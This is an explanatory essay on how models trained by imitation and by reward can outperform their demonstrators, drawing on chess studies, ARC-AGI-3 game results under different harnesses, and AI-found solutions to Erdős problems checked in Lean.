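The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected in a blog post that the models in this study were tiny, and that real reasoning models work in ordinary language, which lets them check a step or try another approach. The objection is fair, because training a network on only a few kinds of letter puzzle does little to make it learn a general procedure, just as extra demonstrations in the old rooms taught the robots in the manipulation experiments little about new ones. The study shows that practice with written-out reasoning does not always produce general procedures.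 Whether the largest models have learned some anyway has to be tested on those models.

### How a copy can outplay the people it copied

A model that learned only by copying can outperform everyone in its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in those games.

It did so because people make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six different blunders, 10% each. A model that predicts these players perfectly and picks moves with the same probabilities will blunder 60% of the time. But its designer can adjust a setting called the temperature, τ, which changes each probability *p*(*a*) to

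$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. The best move has a probability of about 73% at τ = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1, where the model plays the players' majority choice almost every time. This removes the mistakes that only a few of them make.

This works only if the best move is also the most popular one. If half of the players fall into the same trap and 40% see it, a low temperature makes the model fall into it almost every time. The players therefore have to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' models reached a rating of about 1500 after training on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass those players. The researchers attributed this to less variety in the data.

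Lowering the temperature can also increase a model's competence while reducing its fidelity. At τ = 1, a good model of the driver who brakes late three times out of ten does the same. At a low temperature, it always brakes in time, so it drives better than the driver it copies.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two others. In skill selection, the experts are good at different things, and the model answers each question as the right expert would. In skill generalisation, the model combines what different experts know. For example, if one expert knows which valley a river rises in and another knows which country the valley is in, the model could name the country where the river rises, although neither expert could. They studied all three effects with simulated experts whose knowledge they controlled,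 and found that varied data helped.

A model trained on most recorded text can combine the behaviour of many experts, which helps explain how it can be competent in so many fields while only copying. But averaging alone can only select from what some of the demonstrators would do, so it won't produce a proof that none of them could write.

Copying can also transfer very little skill. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined the then-popular shortcut of fine-tuning open models, such as Meta's LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers. The resulting models followed instructions better and adopted ChatGPT's style, and crowd workers had trouble telling their answers from ChatGPT's. But the models fell short on facts, programming and problem solving.

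The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the records contained. Every answer from ChatGPT shows its confident, well-organised style, while any particular fact may appear once or never, so a fairly small set of answers covers the style thoroughly but includes very little of the knowledge. The chess network trained on many games, and every move in them was an example of the skill it had to learn.

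Later results suggest that copying can also transfer problem-solving ability if the records show the steps. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1, most of them worked solutions. The small models became much better at mathematics, but they were copying a machine that had learned partly by trial and reward.

### Rewarding success instead of agreement

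Instead of agreement with a demonstrator, reinforcement learning uses a score *r* for the model's own attempts. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

where *s* is the problem, *a* is an attempt by the model, and 𝔼 averages over attempts. For a mathematical problem, *r* might be 1 if a program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula refers to what a person did or would do.

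The standard way to improve the score is to follow its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise it fastest:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Cloning raises the log-probability of what the demonstrator did. With a score of 0 or 1, this formula raises the log-probability of the model's own successful attempts, and failed attempts have no effect. The model is in effect cloning its own successes, and no human standard limits how good those can become. Leela improved similarly, by playing chess against itself.

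The model must already succeed sometimes, though. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, training can make that solution much more common. If it never solves the problem, *r* is always 0, so the gradient is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. The first successes usually have to come from what the model learned by copying.

Researchers therefore disagree about how much of a reasoning model's ability is really new. In 2025 a group led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University gave base models and their reward-trained versions hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when any success among many attempts counted. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 256 independent attempts with probability

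$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994$$

On this evidence, training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia reported in the same year that much longer training led to solutions the base model never found, even with the most attempts they tested. Both results could be right, since training may first strengthen existing abilities and only later build on them.

This training can also make a model less like people, as Binz and colleagues found when they compared base models with post-trained ones.

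### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test from ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs puzzles to be new to machines but manageable for ordinary people. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover what their actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games with no prior knowledge of them.

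For each level, the score compares the number of actions *a* that the machine needed with the number *h* that a person needed:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The person is the second-best of ten first-time players. If *h* is 10 and the machine takes 100 actions, it scores 1%. A machine that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the person would score 63%.

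When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37% in the first published results and 0.50% after a revision. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game when researchers ran it with software they had written for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same kind of help.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses AI tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with a correct strategy that staff wrote for each public game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the results. The models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combinations of keys was Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Opus 4.7 worked out that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but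 didn't realise that it had to aim the container before pouring. In both kinds of mistake, the models recognised familiar fragments but failed to combine them into rules they hadn't met before, as the coverage explanation predicts.

Scores then rose quickly. In this table, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older material to make room.

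| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at release (March 2026) | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later figures for the standard set-up are less certain because they come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the ordinary test had discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

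Only scores from the same set-up are comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The extra memory in the provider's set-up has a large effect. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% there, far above its best score in the standard set-up. The extra memory contains no hints about the games, however, and François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all customers.

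More human text can't easily explain a rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, because the models had already trained on most of what was available. Practice is a more likely cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format had become public, and could have had the model practise on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so this is only a possibility.

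One outside test gives it some support. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of a particular type.

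If developers did train on similar games, they extended the observed domain to cover at least part of the test. Each game would still be new, but many would lie between games the model had trained on, so playing them would count as interpolation under the working definition. Developers had no such chance to prepare the models tested in March, which failed almost completely. Good results on one kind of puzzle also don't ensure good results on another. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a small model called Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

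Coverage alone still can't explain how Astra played. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning its moves. This would be useful to a player with a general procedure for learning rules, but not to one that only recognised familiar games. Astra may well have learned that procedure by practising on similar games, in which case the second and third explanations are both right. How far the procedure extends beyond games of this type is unknown. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

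### Questions nobody had answered

A developer can make a new game more familiar to a model by training it on similar games, but no training text contains the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and by the summer of 2026, AI companies had announced solutions to several. Quanta Magazine describes one solution that relied on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

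Announcements don't show how often the models fail, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed a list of 68 conjectures in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and apparently difficult ones that were still open in August. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

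A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The low scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. These brought its total to five successes, at a cost of more than $220,000. They tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each without success.

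One of the five is a 1931 problem that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. That solution cost $405, which is over the limit, so it doesn't count towards the two.

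More solutions followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and on any budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two out of 68.

These results rule out the simplest coverage explanation, that the model found an answer somebody had already written down, but the methods it used may still have been in its training text. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everybody had missed. Experts will need time to judge how much is new in these proofs. Astra disproved one of the conjectures six times, and on a first look it used three distinct arguments, which suggests that it wasn't drawing on a single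 remembered one.

Reinforcement learning also suits formal mathematics, because Lean can check proofs automatically. A model can use the same check to test and repair its proof during an attempt. The successes don't show what the same model would do in a field where it has no way to find out that it is wrong.

A correct proof is evidence of competence but can't be evidence of fidelity, because no person had solved these problems. If anything, it is evidence against fidelity. A typical mathematician given the 1931 problem for 27 hours, the time Astra took in its cheaper solution, would probably not have solved it. A faithful copy of that mathematician would also have failed, perhaps after trying the usual approaches.

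ARC-AGI-3 does have records of people playing, so researchers could use it to test how faithfully models copy human behaviour by comparing which wrong theories people and machines tried, how long they held on to them and where they gave up. The published score measures none of this. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it played impressively but predicted a typical person's performance poorly.
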